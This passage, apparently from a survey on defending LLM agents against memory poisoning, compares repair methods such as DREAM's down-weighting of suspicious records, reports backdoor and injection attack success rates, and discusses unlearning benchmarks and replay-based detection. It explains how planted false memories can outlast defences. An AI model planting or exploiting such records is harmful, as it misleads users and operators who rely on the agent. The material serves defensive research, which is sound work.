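The experiment provides little evidence about cleaning up descendants. The software examined 143 derived memories, classified 141 as having independent support, and removed none of the 143 from use. One trusted source is enough to keep a memory, even if that source supports only part of the content. In the Norvik example, the manager's message about delivery times would be enough to keep the buying guide, including the false claim about Norvik.

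Wang and colleagues also adapted 50 cases from another benchmark, most with several poisoned memories. Following the links and redoing selected steps repaired 68.0% of the cases, but 5.9% of the repaired cases failed again. The next best method repaired 54.0%.

### Making suspicious records harder to retrieve

*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents a repair method called DREAM that needs neither links nor a list of faulty records. DREAM gives every record a weight between 0 and 1 and multiplies the record's similarity to a request by that weight. A record with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 scores only 0.09, so it rarely reaches the agent.

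To set the weights, DREAM adds a little random noise to each record's embedding. It then measures how similar the noisy version is to the original, and whether it is clearly closer to the original than to the average of all records. A third measure, "semantic coherence", is calculated from the same similarity as the first. Over repeated checks, records with unusually low scores lose weight, while useful records regain it.

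The table shows results with GPT-5.4-mini for two kinds of attack. A backdoor record takes effect when a request contains a certain trigger, and an injection attack plants false records through ordinary-looking questions. MIMIC-III and eICU are the hospital databases described earlier, and StrategyQA is a set of general-knowledge questions. Each cell gives the attack's success rate, followed by the agent's accuracy on harmless requests.

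| Attack and task | No defence | LLM auditor | A-MemGuard | DREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, eICU | 100% / 71% | 100% / 80% | 65% / 74% | 2% / 85% |
| Backdoor, MIMIC-III | 100% / 55% | 38% / 56% | 12% / 54% | 0% / 62% |
| Backdoor, StrategyQA | 60% / 26% | 22% / 31% | 7% / 47% | 0% / 61% |
| Injection, eICU | 91% / 70% | 73% / 58% | 14% / 58% | 2% / 77% |
| Injection, MIMIC-III | 63% / 44% | 65% / 50% | 0% / 42% | 0% / 49% |
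| Injection, StrategyQA | 91% / 29% | 0% / 53% | 69% / 20% | 12% / 58% |

DREAM did best overall, although the LLM auditor stopped more injection attacks on StrategyQA. For ten requests, DREAM took 178 seconds and used about 46,500 tokens (the units of text an LLM processes), compared with about 380 seconds and 74,700 tokens for A-MemGuard.

Some results suggest that the method is sensitive to its settings. In the backdoor test on eICU, dropping the coherence measure raised the attack's success rate from 2% to 77%, but dropping the first measure as well brought it back to 2%. The accuracy figures for the backdoor tests on eICU and StrategyQA are also the best that Liu and colleagues found while varying the settings, so a new user might get lower accuracy.

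DREAM does not test whether a record is true. The record of the envelope order is an ordinary account of an ordinary purchase, so its embedding may look perfectly normal. A record of success also slows the loss of weight. DREAM multiplies a suspicious record's weight by $e^{-\lambda}$ at each check, where

$$\lambda = \lambda_0\,(1 + ks)(1-c).$$

Here $s$ is how suspicious the record looks and $c$ is how useful it has been, both from 0 to 1. With the best settings on eICU, $\lambda_0 = 0.4$ and $k = 10$, a record with $s = 1$ and $c = 0$ keeps about 1% of its weight after one check. If $c$ is 0.9 instead, the record keeps 64% after one check and takes ten checks to fall to about 1%. A false note that leads to punctual deliveries could therefore last much longer than one that leads to complaints.

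### Unlearning in agents with stored state

Machine unlearning originally meant removing the influence of chosen training data from a model. An agent may also keep unwanted information in summaries, unfinished plans and saved intermediate results. Lin and colleagues describe execution-state unlearning, which returns the agent to the point before it read the unwanted item and replays the later steps without it. The system must be able to reproduce those steps, including any random choices, and the method can't take back an email the agent has already sent.

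They also describe several tests of whether an agent has really forgotten something. AfterDeleteBench compares an agent that saw an item and then deleted it with one that never saw it. This matters for poisoning too, because an agent might choose Norvik even if it had never seen the false note. MemCut separates what an ordinary search still finds from what an LLM can work out when given the surviving records directly. The buying guide could remain intact even if a search no longer returns the note. AUBench also tests whether the agent can recover deleted information through its tools, as it could if the altered page were still online.

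### Real clicks that fake accounts caused

A shop has the same problem after it deletes fake accounts. Suppose 50 fake clicks cause its recommender to show lamp B 10,000 extra times, and 8% of those showings lead to genuine clicks. Those 800 genuine clicks remain after the shop removes the fake ones.

If the shop ranks by click counts, those 800 clicks still distort the ranking. Suppose the extra showings would otherwise have gone to lamp A, which 10% of visitors click on, so A has missed 1,000 clicks. Together with the 50 fake clicks and B's 800 genuine ones, this shifts the difference between the two lamps by 1,850 clicks in B's favour. Deleting the fake clicks removes only 50 of them. Even if the shop also deleted B's 800 genuine clicks, A would still be missing its 1,000.

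If the shop ranks by clicks per showing, the same 800 clicks are useful evidence. They came from 10,000 showings, so they correctly give B a rate of 8%. As long as A's record is accurate, the shop can see that A is better. Deleting B's genuine clicks but keeping the showings would do harm, because B would appear to have had no clicks in 10,000 showings.

Rates can still mislead if the extra showings were unusual. B may have appeared at the top of the page, where any lamp gets more clicks, or the fake accounts may have linked it to customers who especially like that style. The shop should then compare the lamps in similar positions on the page and among similar customers.

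### Detecting a loop

An operator could look for a loop by counting how many records descend from each outside source. A high count alone is weak evidence of a loop, since an honest source can also lead to many records. A count that keeps rising is more suspicious if the agent read the source only once. This check is inferred from the model of loop gain, and it requires links between records. The closest test is of MemShield, which checks groups of retrieved records but doesn't track the growth in records descended from one source.

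The operator could also track each source's share of the retrieved records over time. Suppose ten sources each normally supply 10% of the records, and the agent retrieves 20 records a week. If the retrievals were independent, a given source would supply five or more records in about 4% of weeks by chance. With ten sources, an alarm set at five records would go off falsely roughly every two or three weeks. A change in the agent's tasks could also raise a source's share. MemoryGraft and *Zombie Agents* measured the share of poisoned records in search results to show the effect of an attack, not to test an alarm.

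Researchers have tested replay, which runs the agent on the same task with and without a suspect record. Shang and colleagues used it to screen new skills, running the agent on 14 separate tasks with and without each skill and rejecting the skill if the success rate fell. With all their filters in place, the agent's success rate reached 72% in round five. Without replay it reached 62%, the largest drop from removing any one filter. Shang and colleagues say the replay requires no LLM calls, but running the agent normally means running its LLM. At their average of roughly 0.9 million tokens per task, testing one skill on 14 tasks would take about 12 million tokens.

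Replay has done less well at finding faults afterwards. Wang and colleagues adapted MemAudit, an existing method that estimates how much each memory influenced the result. On their 150 cases, their version removed only 31% of the faulty memories and repaired 32% of the cases, even though it could use the correct answers to judge influence. The original method might do better.

Copies make replay harder. If the operator removes only the Norvik note and repeats the order for chairs, the agent may still choose Norvik because of the envelope and toner records, which would make the note look harmless. The operator has to remove the note and its descendants together, which again requires links between them. One replay is also not enough, because the LLM's answers vary randomly. If the false records raise the chance of choosing Norvik from 50% to 80%, the operator would need roughly 40 runs with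 them and 40 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, the runs would show only that the records influence the choice. A true record of a good price could have the same effect, so the operator would still have to check the claim with the finance department.
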